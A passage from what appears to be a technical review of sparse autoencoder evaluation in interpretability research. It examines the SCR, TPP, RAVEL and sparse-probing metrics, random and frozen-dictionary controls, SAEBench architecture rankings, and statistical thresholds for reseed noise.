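Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the evaluator zeroes the latents for class $i$. The damage is $D_{i,j} = A_j - A_{i,j}$, and the score is

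$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\, D_{i,i} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{i,j} .$$

Here is an invented example with three professions.

| Latents zeroed | Damage to dentist probe | Damage to accountant probe | Damage to filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Accountant | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Filmmaker | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The average damage to the targeted probes is 0.25, and the average damage to the others is 0.02, so the score is 0.23. An SAE whose latents damaged every probe equally would score 0, however large the damage.

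The published formulas differ slightly from this one. SAEBench subtracts the accuracy before ablation from the accuracy afterwards, which would give good SAEs negative scores if taken literally. The 2024 paper does the same and takes the maximum over classes instead of the mean. With damage defined as above, the maximum would give 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26 in the example.

TPP scores also have a lower maximum than SCR scores. If half the test texts belong to the class, a probe that has lost all information about it has an accuracy of about 0.5. A probe that starts at 0.95 can therefore lose about 0.45, so a TPP score of 0.35 is close to the maximum, while an SCR score of 0.35 is about a third of the maximum.

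### Why zeroing was thought a stricter test

Steering, which means setting a latent to an unusually high or negative value, can succeed even when an SAE has split a concept across many latents. Suppose ten latents each add 1 to a gender probe's output. An evaluator who finds only one of them can set its contribution to −9 and cancel the other nine. Zeroing that latent instead would leave 90% of the gender signal in place.

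SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) describes two properties tested by zeroing latents. Completeness means that a small group of latents captures the whole concept, and isolation means that different concepts have different latents. An SAE also loses completeness if it leaves part of the gender signal in its reconstruction error, because SCR and TPP add that error back after zeroing the latents.

An ablation can get a perfect SCR score without removing all of the unwanted cue, because the wanted signal only has to outweigh what remains. Suppose profession moves the biased probe's output by 2 and gender moves it by 3. For a female professor, the two effects have opposite signs and gender's is larger, so the probe classifies her as a nurse. If the ablation reduces the effect of gender from 3 to 1, profession has the larger effect and the probe classifies everyone correctly. The SCR score is then perfect,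 although a third of the gender signal remains.

SAEBench's unlearning test, which has only one usable question set for Gemma-2-2B, relies on steering instead of zeroing.

### How many latents to zero

The number of ablated latents, N, determines how concentrated a concept must be for an SAE to score well. If an SAE splits gender into 50 latents, ablating 5 latents can remove only a small part of it. Ablating 500 can remove all 50, but the other 450 may carry information about something else. On the public SAE that Chanin tested, the mean SCR score rose from 0.174 with 10 latents to 0.351 with 500, and mean TPP rose from 0.094 with 50 latents to 0.345 with 500.

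SAEBench reports results for six values of N from 5 to 500 and uses 20 for its main results, because a person could reasonably inspect 20 latents. Differences between architectures were similar for N from 5 to 50 but not for N = 500.

For most architectures, SCR scores at a fixed N fell as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. One possible reason is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the decline, because it persisted across different values of N. They suspect that larger dictionaries split or absorb concepts more often.

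Nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for a concept, and the 2024 paper calls the choice of N an open problem. It increased N until different SAEs had significantly different scores.

### The checks offered in 2024

Karvonen and colleagues had no list of true features, so they checked whether the scores behaved as they expected a measure of quality to. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and added public JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma. The main results below are for layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with up to 50 latents ablated and the language-model judge.

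| Check | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Do scores rise as the SAE trains? | Yes; on average, 85% of the final score after a tenth of training | Yes; TopK SAEs reached 80% of their final score after a tenth of training, ReLU SAEs after about a third |
| Do newer architectures score higher? | TopK and JumpReLU beat ReLU | TopK and JumpReLU beat ReLU |
| Do scores agree with and without the judge? | Correlation of 0.81 | Correlation of 0.88 |

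SCR scores for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs also peaked at an L0 between 20 and 100, roughly where researchers had found latents easiest to interpret. TPP scores peaked at a quite different L0, which was above 400 in SAEBench. This disagreement is awkward because the two tests use nearly the same method, and the 2024 paper recommends investigating it further.

These checks are encouraging but not very demanding. The team raised N until the SAEs' scores differed, so that difference is partly a result of how they chose N. The scores also don't always rise during training. Chanin later found that both fell during longer training runs when he ablated 500 latents.

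The agreement with the judge matters most for SAEBench, which relies on the version without a judge. The judge rated, from 0 to 4, how strongly each latent related to a concept, and the team kept a low threshold because the judge often missed real connections. After the team adjusted its instructions using 60 hand-labeled examples, the judge's agreement with people was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

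There is also an important exception to the high correlations. Without the judge, an untrained ReLU SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its L0 of about 9,000, which means it had far more active latents than the activation has dimensions. The versions with and without the judge began to agree once training had made the SAE sparser.

### The same probe selects and scores

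The random SAE's result points to a weakness in TPP's design. The evaluator uses the dentist probe to choose which latents to zero, then counts damage to that same probe as success. Even in a meaningless dictionary, some latents will happen to point partly in the probe's direction, and the ranking is designed to find them.

With thousands of active latents, this can produce a good score. Each selected latent has some overlap with the dentist probe, plus random components in other directions. When the evaluator removes many of them together, the overlaps add up while the random components partly cancel. The combined effect resembles removing the probe's own direction, which harms the dentist probe more than the others. This would explain the random SAE's score, though the 2024 paper doesn't test the explanation. A sparse SAE has fewer active latents to choose from on each text, so the problem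 should be smaller.

SCR is less circular in SAEBench's version because one probe selects the latents and another measures the result. Success also requires the second probe to improve at something it wasn't selected for, which is less likely to happen by chance than damage. But both probes read the same activations, and the biased one has also learned gender, so their weights probably overlap. Removing directions that resemble the gender probe can therefore improve the result even when no single latent represents gender.

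The judge guarded against this by requiring the selected latents to make sense on their own. SAEBench defends leaving the judge out by reporting that both people and language models found the automatically selected latents interpretable and relevant to the target concepts. This is reassuring for the SAEs examined, but if another SAE's selected latents were uninterpretable or irrelevant, the score wouldn't reveal it.

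Retraining, the optional last step of SHIFT, would provide another safeguard. After zeroing the dentist latents, an evaluator could train a new dentist probe on the altered activations. If the new probe did as well as the old one did before the ablation, the ablation would have disabled the old probe without removing the concept. Neither SCR nor TPP includes this step.

Chanin has since compared both tests with planted features and advises against using either to evaluate SAEs.

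### Claims that rest on SCR

Several papers have used SCR to argue that a new kind of SAE separates concepts better. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) propose an SAE that activates more latents on complex texts than on simple ones. On layer 3 of Pythia-160M, it had much higher SCR scores than seven kinds of baseline SAE when 10 or 20 latents were ablated. Yao and colleagues interpret this as "superior concept disentanglement". Their SAE also beat most of the baselines on TPP, although Matryoshka SAEs did well.

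All the SAEs in this comparison had very little training. Yao and colleagues used 250,000 activations, or about 15 for each of the 16,384 latents, whereas SAEBench used 500 million. In the 2024 checks, SAEs had reached 85% of their final SCR score after 20 million tokens, 80 times as much data as AdaptiveK received. The result may therefore show that AdaptiveK learns faster, but not that it would still separate concepts better after full training. Using Pythia-160M also limits the result, since SCR results on that model don't always match those on Gemma-2-2B.

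*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have a dot product of 1. This improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated latents that never activate. The paper then used SCR to test whether the latents were also more useful, in SAEs with 65,000 latents. On Pythia-160M, aligned training scored higher than ordinary training at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training scored slightly higher up to an L0 of about 110. Above that, aligned training scored higher, by a margin that grew with L0.

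Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be more selective about which latents it activates. The Gemma results suggest the opposite, since alignment helps more at higher L0, where more latents are active. The crossover also falls in the middle of the L0 range that SAEBench recommends for comparisons, 20 to 200, so whether aligned training improves SCR on Gemma-2-2B depends on the L0 a researcher uses.

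Their paper describes SCR's classifier as trained on SAE latents, but SAEBench trains it on the model's activations. A classifier trained on latents would differ for each SAE, so a higher score could come from a classifier that was easier to correct. SAEBench's procedure tests every SAE on the same biased classifier.

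## Controls that show what a score owes to the learned dictionary

An SAE can do well on a labeled-concept test for reasons unrelated to the features it learned. The concept may be easy to read from almost any set of directions, a trained mask may account for most of the score, or the dictionary may be so large that some latent fits the label by chance. A control replaces one part of the procedure with something random or simpler and leaves the rest unchanged. If the score hardly changes, the original score is weak evidence about the replaced part.

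### Baselines without a dictionary

The simplest control replaces the SAE's latents with other features, such as the activation's raw coordinates, the model's neurons or the activations' principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues computed principal components from 200 million activations and treated each one as a latent. These components are learned from data, but there are no more of them than the activation has coordinates, and nearly all are active on every token.

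On sparse probing, every SAE in the suite scores higher than raw coordinates, which score 0.65, and the SAEs' advantage over principal components grows considerably between k = 1 and k = 5. SAEs also beat raw coordinates, principal components and neurons on automated interpretability. But on RAVEL, a mask on raw coordinates does at least as well as a mask on SAE latents.

Beating coordinates on sparse probing is a weak test of an SAE, because an evaluator who picks the best of 65,000 latents has many more chances of a lucky fit than one who picks the best of 2,304 coordinates. A fairer control has as many latents as the SAE.

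### An SAE on an untrained language model

Another control trains SAEs on an untrained language model. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, and others on the same network with its initial random weights. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens.

The SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR than those on the random model, which did about as well as raw coordinates or worse. High scores on these two tests therefore depend on something the language model learned.

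TPP gave the opposite result, with higher scores for SAEs on the random model. Karvonen and colleagues caution against treating this as proof that the test is bad. The random model's probes start at a much lower accuracy, so the two scores may not be comparable.

The random network's lower starting accuracy doesn't explain its higher score. A probe that starts at 84% can lose only 34 points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 94% can lose 44. One possible explanation is that a random network still carries the input's words, so its SAE may have a latent for the word "dentist". Zeroing that latent would damage the dentist probe and leave the others intact. A trained network also infers the profession from context, so its probe would still have other evidence after the latent was zeroed. Karvonen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

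The same control gives a clearer result on chess, where Karvonen, Wright and colleagues knew the exact state of the board. Shi and colleagues compare two scores in their survey. Coverage measures how well single latents classify properties of the board. The other score measures how well an evaluator can rebuild the board from high-precision latents.

| Method | Coverage | Rebuilding the board |
|---|---|---|
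| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The chess study also shows why evaluators should exclude easy cases. At layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 on reconstructing the board. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent step in the language-model benchmarks. An example would be deleting pronouns from the biographies before testing for gender.

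### Training around frozen random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. Their three controls are:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use each one.
- Frozen encoder: each latent responds to a random direction in the activation, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
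- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, and 131,072 for layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

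| Layer | SAE | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 | Trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, 19 | Trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.512 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.818 | 0.493 |
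| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.823 | 0.509 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.492 |
| Llama, 16 | Trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

No single control matches the trained SAE on both sparse probing and RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs, but the scores they cite come from two different controls. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72. At layer 12, the soft-frozen SAE does as well as the trained one on RAVEL but scores 0.126 lower on probing with five latents.

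The trained SAEs also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds per SAE, the other comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

Even so, the gaps are small for such severe restrictions. At layer 12 with k = 1, the SAE with a frozen decoder scores 0.192 above chance, which is 87% of the trained SAE's 0.221. The share falls to about 59% if the baseline is the 0.65 accuracy of raw coordinates instead of chance. An SAE's raw score therefore greatly overstates how much its learned directions contribute.

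The frozen encoder is the more direct control for sparse probing because the test uses only the encoder. At layer 12, the frozen encoder scores 0.638 at k = 1, about the same as raw coordinates. The trained encoder scores 0.083 higher than the frozen one at k = 1 and 0.118 higher at k = 5, so its learned directions contribute to the score.

### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves more freedom than it may seem to. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, the decoder may use

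$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u .$$

Its cosine similarity with $u$ is then 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore point substantially toward a learned concept.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a decoder almost certainly can't represent a given feature. With $m$ latents, $n$ dimensions and a limit of $\tau$, they bound the probability that any latent can reach the feature's exact direction by

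$$m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2} = 73{,}728 \times e^{-737} \approx 5 \times 10^{-316} .$$

This rules out an exact match but not a partial one, and a partial match may be enough for RAVEL.

Stricter limits help show how much the learned part matters. At a limit of 0.95, where a latent's similarity with $u$ can be at most 0.31, the RAVEL score at layer 12 is still 0.681. With the decoder fully frozen from the same kind of random start, it is 0.562. Most of the drop therefore occurs between the 0.95 limit and full freezing. The small adjustments allowed at 0.95 may help because they move latents toward concepts, or because they improve reconstruction. Variance explained also falls over this step, from 0.691 to 0.430, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

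### Layers where RAVEL separates nothing

At the other two layers, all the RAVEL scores in the table lie between 0.49 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from leaving the model unchanged. One control for Llama, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder, explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on sparse probing, which is chance. Its RAVEL score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained JumpReLU SAE.

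An SAE that explains no variance gives the model nearly the same activation for every city. If the model still depended on the original activation, its answers would be ruined and the score would fall far below 0.5. The model has probably copied the relevant facts to later tokens by this layer, so changing the activation at the city's own token has little effect. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same effect in their absorption test, where ablating latents on the original token no longer makes a difference in later layers.

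Shi and colleagues therefore treat layer 12 of Gemma as the only one of the three RAVEL comparisons that is informative. Evaluators can check a layer in advance by replacing the whole activation for Paris with the one for Tokyo. If the model still places Paris in France, no SAE can score well on Cause at that layer.

### Two damaged SAEs

Chanin damaged copies of a finished SAE instead of training a restricted one. The original was a public JumpReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one copy, he shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent fired on the same texts as before but added some other latent's direction. In the other, he randomized the weights and set a single threshold that gave nearly the same L0 as the original (124.5, compared with 124.7). Matching L0 matters because a random SAE with thousands of active latents can score well on TPP.

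The probing scores below are for k = 5, and the SCR and TPP scores are for 10 ablated latents.

| Test | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

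Chanin used fewer datasets and latents than usual for some of these tests, so the scores are comparable only within the table.

Shuffling leaves the first three scores unchanged because those tests use only the encoder. SCR drops to zero, which shows that it depends on each latent having the right direction. TPP also drops, but the intact SAE's score varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.029) that the drop is weaker evidence.

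The random SAE's score of 0.744 is a reason for caution about sparse probing, because its latents learned nothing, yet its margin over chance is about two-thirds of the intact SAE's. One reason it scores so well is that probing selects the best matches from many latents. If a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with a concept's direction, the best of 16,384 will have a similarity of about 0.08. This estimate treats all directions in the activation space alike, although real activations are spread unevenly across them, but it shows how a large dictionary helps. The other reason is that the labels are often easy to predict from the activations, so even a latent that overlaps weakly with the concept's direction can help predict them.

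### Why the controls disagree about RAVEL

Chanin's results suggest that RAVEL scores depend heavily on the learned dictionary, while Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that they hardly do. The two papers' controls remove different things. Chanin's random SAE has no trained weights, so its reconstructions are meaningless, whereas the unfrozen parts of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs still learn to reconstruct activations.

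This difference matters for RAVEL because SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error. A frozen SAE preserves many of the facts about Paris, and mask training can then search tens of thousands of latents for a combination that changes the country.

Other frozen SAEs at layer 12 fit this explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen encoder's directions to match the activations' covariance, the SAE explained 11% of the variance and scored 0.400 on RAVEL. The soft-frozen SAE explained 79% and scored 0.728. But reconstruction isn't the only factor, since the frozen encoder in the main table beats the frozen decoder on RAVEL despite explaining less variance.

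Together, the two studies show that a good RAVEL score requires a reasonable reconstruction, but they don't show that it requires decoder directions close to the model's features. To separate the effect of reconstruction quality from that of the decoder directions, an evaluator could compare trained and frozen SAEs that explain the same share of the variance. It would also help to report the model's accuracy on reconstructed activations without a swap, as Chaudhary and Geiger did for GPT-2 small.

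### A circuit task where frozen directions fail

There is also evidence that learned directions matter for changing a model's behavior. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task whose computation in GPT-2 small researchers had already traced. Given "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Ann". Because researchers know which properties of the sentence matter, they can build a supervised dictionary for those properties and compare an SAE with it.

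In one test, sparse control, the evaluator replaces an activation with the one from an altered sentence, records the effect on the model's output, and tries to reproduce that effect by editing only a few latents. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE with a frozen decoder did much worse on this test than trained SAEs.

The limit on edits probably explains much of the difference from RAVEL, whose mask may copy any number of latents. Ten random directions that each have a similarity of 0.08 with a concept's direction capture at most about 6% of its squared length, while one well-matched latent could capture nearly all of it. A frozen dictionary therefore needs many latents to make the change. If so, limiting how many latents the RAVEL mask may copy should widen the gap between trained and frozen SAEs. The circuit task is also much narrower than RAVEL, so the difference could have other causes.

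### Similar scores from different dictionaries

Controls with random parts show whether a score requires learned features. Two trained SAEs can also have the same score but different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million, using four architectures and three language models.

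Many SAEBench scores were close to their full-data values with far less training data. Sparse probing and TPP scores changed little, while SCR and RAVEL scores varied without a consistent trend. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the RAVEL score was 0.657 with 5 million activations and 0.641 with 500 million.

The latents themselves were much less similar. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in the smaller run with one in the full run, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. These results are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

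| Training activations | Both pairings agree | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Agreement between the pairings is weak evidence that two latents represent the same thing. In one pair from the ReLU SAEs, a latent for medical topics in the smaller run was matched with a latent for mathematical expressions and code in the full run. Two of the three published example pairs have the same latent number in both SAEs, so some of the agreement may also come from a shared random initialization.

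The full run isn't ground truth either. Chanin cites earlier work in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. Some of the mismatch may therefore have nothing to do with the amount of data, and a shared latent could still be wrong. The result still matters to someone who wants to use a particular "nurse" latent, because a good benchmark score doesn't mean that another training run would find the same latent.

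### Which controls to run

Shuffling a decoder takes almost no compute, while training a frozen SAE takes about as much as training the original. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each. They recommend training all three of their controls with the same data and settings as the new SAE, using several seeds where possible. They also recommend interpreting the gap between the SAE and its controls separately for each test instead of giving an overall pass or fail.

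| Control | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Raw coordinates or principal components | If they match the SAE, the test gives no reason to prefer its latents. |
| SAE on a random language model | If it scores as well, the test may be picking up the input's wording; compare probe accuracies before comparing TPP scores. |
| Random SAE with the same size and L0 | Use its probing score as the floor, in place of 0.5. |
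| Frozen encoder | On sparse probing, the gap to the trained SAE estimates what the learned encoder directions add. |
| Frozen and soft-frozen decoders | On RAVEL, a small gap means that the score is weak evidence for the learned decoder directions. |
| Shuffled decoder | If the score doesn't change, the test can't support claims about what latents add to the activation. |
| Reconstruction without a swap, and a swap of the whole activation | For RAVEL, the first shows which facts the SAE loses and the second whether the layer is early enough. |
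| Second training run with another seed | Treat a latent as a stable finding only if a close match appears in both runs. |

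## Ranking methods and judging whether a difference is real

Researchers mostly use these tests to decide which kind of SAE to train. SAEBench is the largest comparison, but its ranking is useful only where the gaps between methods are larger than the random variation between repeated evaluations or training runs.

### SAEBench's ranking

The suite covers seven architectures, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), two language models (Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and Pythia-160M at layer 8) and six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640), which makes 252 combinations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which re-evaluates the whole suite, also counts 252 SAEs, so each combination has only one training run. The suite therefore can't show how much a score would change with another training seed. Karvonen and colleagues could set L0 exactly only for the TopK family,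 and the other SAEs sometimes missed their targets.

Among the SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. Their lead was clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200 and often disappeared above 200. Even between 40 and 200, their lead on sparse probing is doubtful, because a March 2025 update by Karvonen and colleagues describes them as only "near best" on that metric. Their leads on SCR and absorption were much larger, around 30–40%.

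Ranking the methods by reconstruction gives a different order. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs preserved the model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of these differences nearly disappeared, though P-anneal and ReLU still did worse.

ReLU SAEs came last on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. They did about as well as the others on unlearning, and those with an L0 above 200 scored best on sparse probing with one latent. According to the update, the remaining five architectures, designed mainly to improve reconstruction, are often hard to tell apart on SAEBench's metrics. The suite therefore supports a ranking with Matryoshka at the top, ReLU at the bottom and no firm order among the other five.

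Even the rank of ReLU SAEs depends on how they are trained. In SAEBench's first release, in December 2024, they had unusually little absorption. Karvonen and colleagues then switched to a better training procedure, and the new ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any architecture. They believe the earlier ones had so little because a large share of their latents never activated. Differences between architectures always partly reflect differences in training, and researchers usually tune a new method more carefully than its baselines.

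### Larger dictionaries

Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every architecture. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most. Karvonen and colleagues think Matryoshka SAEs avoid much of this decline because their nested dictionaries force them to keep general concepts as well as narrower ones.

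They describe Matryoshka as the only architecture whose separation of concepts improves with size. But in their more detailed results, SCR also rose for ReLU SAEs between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though from a much lower level.

The larger SAEs also had less training data per latent. With 500 million tokens, an SAE with 4,096 latents gets about 122,000 tokens per latent, and one with 65,536 gets about 7,600. Some of the decline could therefore come from too little training. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, provide a partial check. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated versions with up to a million latents and again found that absorption, SCR and TPP got worse as dictionaries grew. But the largest of these dictionaries also had fewer tokens per latent than the smallest, so too little training could still explain some of the decline.

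### How much a score changes when nothing changes

Chanin measured reseed noise by evaluating one finished SAE five times, with a new random seed each time and no stored activations. The SAE is the public one with 65,000 latents from the examples in earlier sections. Since the SAE was the same each time, any spread in its scores comes from the evaluation.

Suppose two SAEs have the same true score, and a single evaluation of either has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between the two scores has variance $2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ were known, 95% of such differences would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\,\sigma$. Chanin had only an estimate $s$ from five runs. To allow for that, he replaced 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

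$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

A gap smaller than $|\Delta|^*$ is not good evidence that one SAE is better. Averaging over $S$ evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold to

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}\,,$$

where $s$ is now the pooled standard deviation of the runs being compared. This gives $2.776 \times 0.816 = 2.27$ standard deviations for three seeds and $2.306 \times 0.632 = 1.46$ for five. Chanin's text rounds these multipliers to 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from his formula and would accept differences that it rejects.

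The table applies the correct multipliers to his standard deviations.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap, one seed | Three seeds | Five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
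| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.015 |

At 20 latents, the setting SAEBench uses for its main results, the single-seed threshold for TPP is larger than the score. This is much less of a problem for SCR, where a 30% lead over a score of 0.263 would be about 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.031. Reseed noise therefore can't explain Matryoshka's advantage on SCR.

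RAVEL's Disentangle score is stable because the errors in Cause and Isolation nearly cancel. If they were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, not 0.001. The errors likely cancel because the trained mask copies more latents in some runs, which changes both the target attribute and the other attributes more often.

### One gap that passes and one that fails

Chanin also evaluated a public SAE with 16,000 latents for the same layer. The two SAEs' average SCR scores with 10 latents ablated were 0.287 and 0.174. The gap of 0.113 would be far above the threshold of 3.93 × 0.008, or 0.031, even if each score came from a single evaluation.

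On TPP with 50 latents ablated, the smaller SAE averaged 0.138, almost 50% higher than the larger SAE's 0.094. The larger SAE's standard deviation was 0.021, so the gap of 0.044 is below the single-seed threshold of 0.083. With all five evaluations of each SAE, the pooled standard deviation is 0.023 and the threshold falls to 0.034, which the same gap exceeds.

These thresholds are rough. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The standard deviation also differs between SAEs. Chanin puts this variation at up to about a factor of two, but his tables contain bigger differences. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.007 for an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 for one on GPT-2 small. The single-seed threshold for the GPT-2 small SAE would be 0.236, which is more than its average score of 0.222. An evaluator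 should therefore recompute the threshold for the SAEs being tested.

The 5% error rate applies only to a single comparison chosen in advance. Seven architectures form 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would show a significant difference by chance.

### Scores that fall during training

Another check is to track a score as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 50 or 100. He trained each on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as SAEBench used, and saved 28 checkpoints.

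Reconstruction, sae-probes, ordinary sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's Disentangle score improved throughout training for all four SAEs. But with 50 or more latents ablated, SCR and TPP fell for every SAE after the first 100 million tokens. With 10 latents, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs. The steeper decline totals about 0.09 over the rest of the run, roughly three times the reseed threshold, so evaluation noise doesn't explain it.

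Chanin concludes that the two tests are faulty, because a measure of quality should not fall as an SAE improves. This assumes that longer training does improve the SAE. Longer training lowers the reconstruction loss, but that loss can reward absorption, and a real increase in absorption could correctly lower SCR. The stronger evidence against TPP is that further training appears to help when 10 latents are ablated and to hurt when 50 are, although the number ablated is an arbitrary setting.

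These results are consistent with the 2024 checks, in which both scores rose during training. In SAEBench's own checkpoints, most metrics reach most of their final score within 50 million tokens, and the decline Chanin reports begins later.

The checkpoints also show how well each score distinguishes the four SAEs. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the jitter between checkpoints of the same SAE, after removing the overall trend. A ratio of 1 means that the differences between SAEs are no larger than the jitter. Reconstruction error had the highest ratio (14.2), followed by sae-probes (5.4 to 6.6, depending on k), ordinary sparse probing with one latent (4.2), SCR with 20 or fewer latents (3.5 to 3.9) and RAVEL's Disentangle score (2.6). RAVEL's Cause and Isolation scores had ratios of 1.0 and 0.7, so using them to pick the best SAE from one checkpoint would be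 close to guessing.

### Four SAEs that differ in one setting

BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs are quite different. Researchers more often compare small variations of one design, so Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE. The versions differed only in how many dictionary sizes, from one to four, he drew at random at each training step. He added the reconstruction errors of the corresponding nested dictionaries to the loss. He trained each version three times, on 300 million tokens, and evaluated checkpoints during training.

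For every score, he split the total variance into three parts: differences between versions, differences between training runs of the same version, and differences between checkpoints of the same run. The share due to the version is

$$\frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}} .$$

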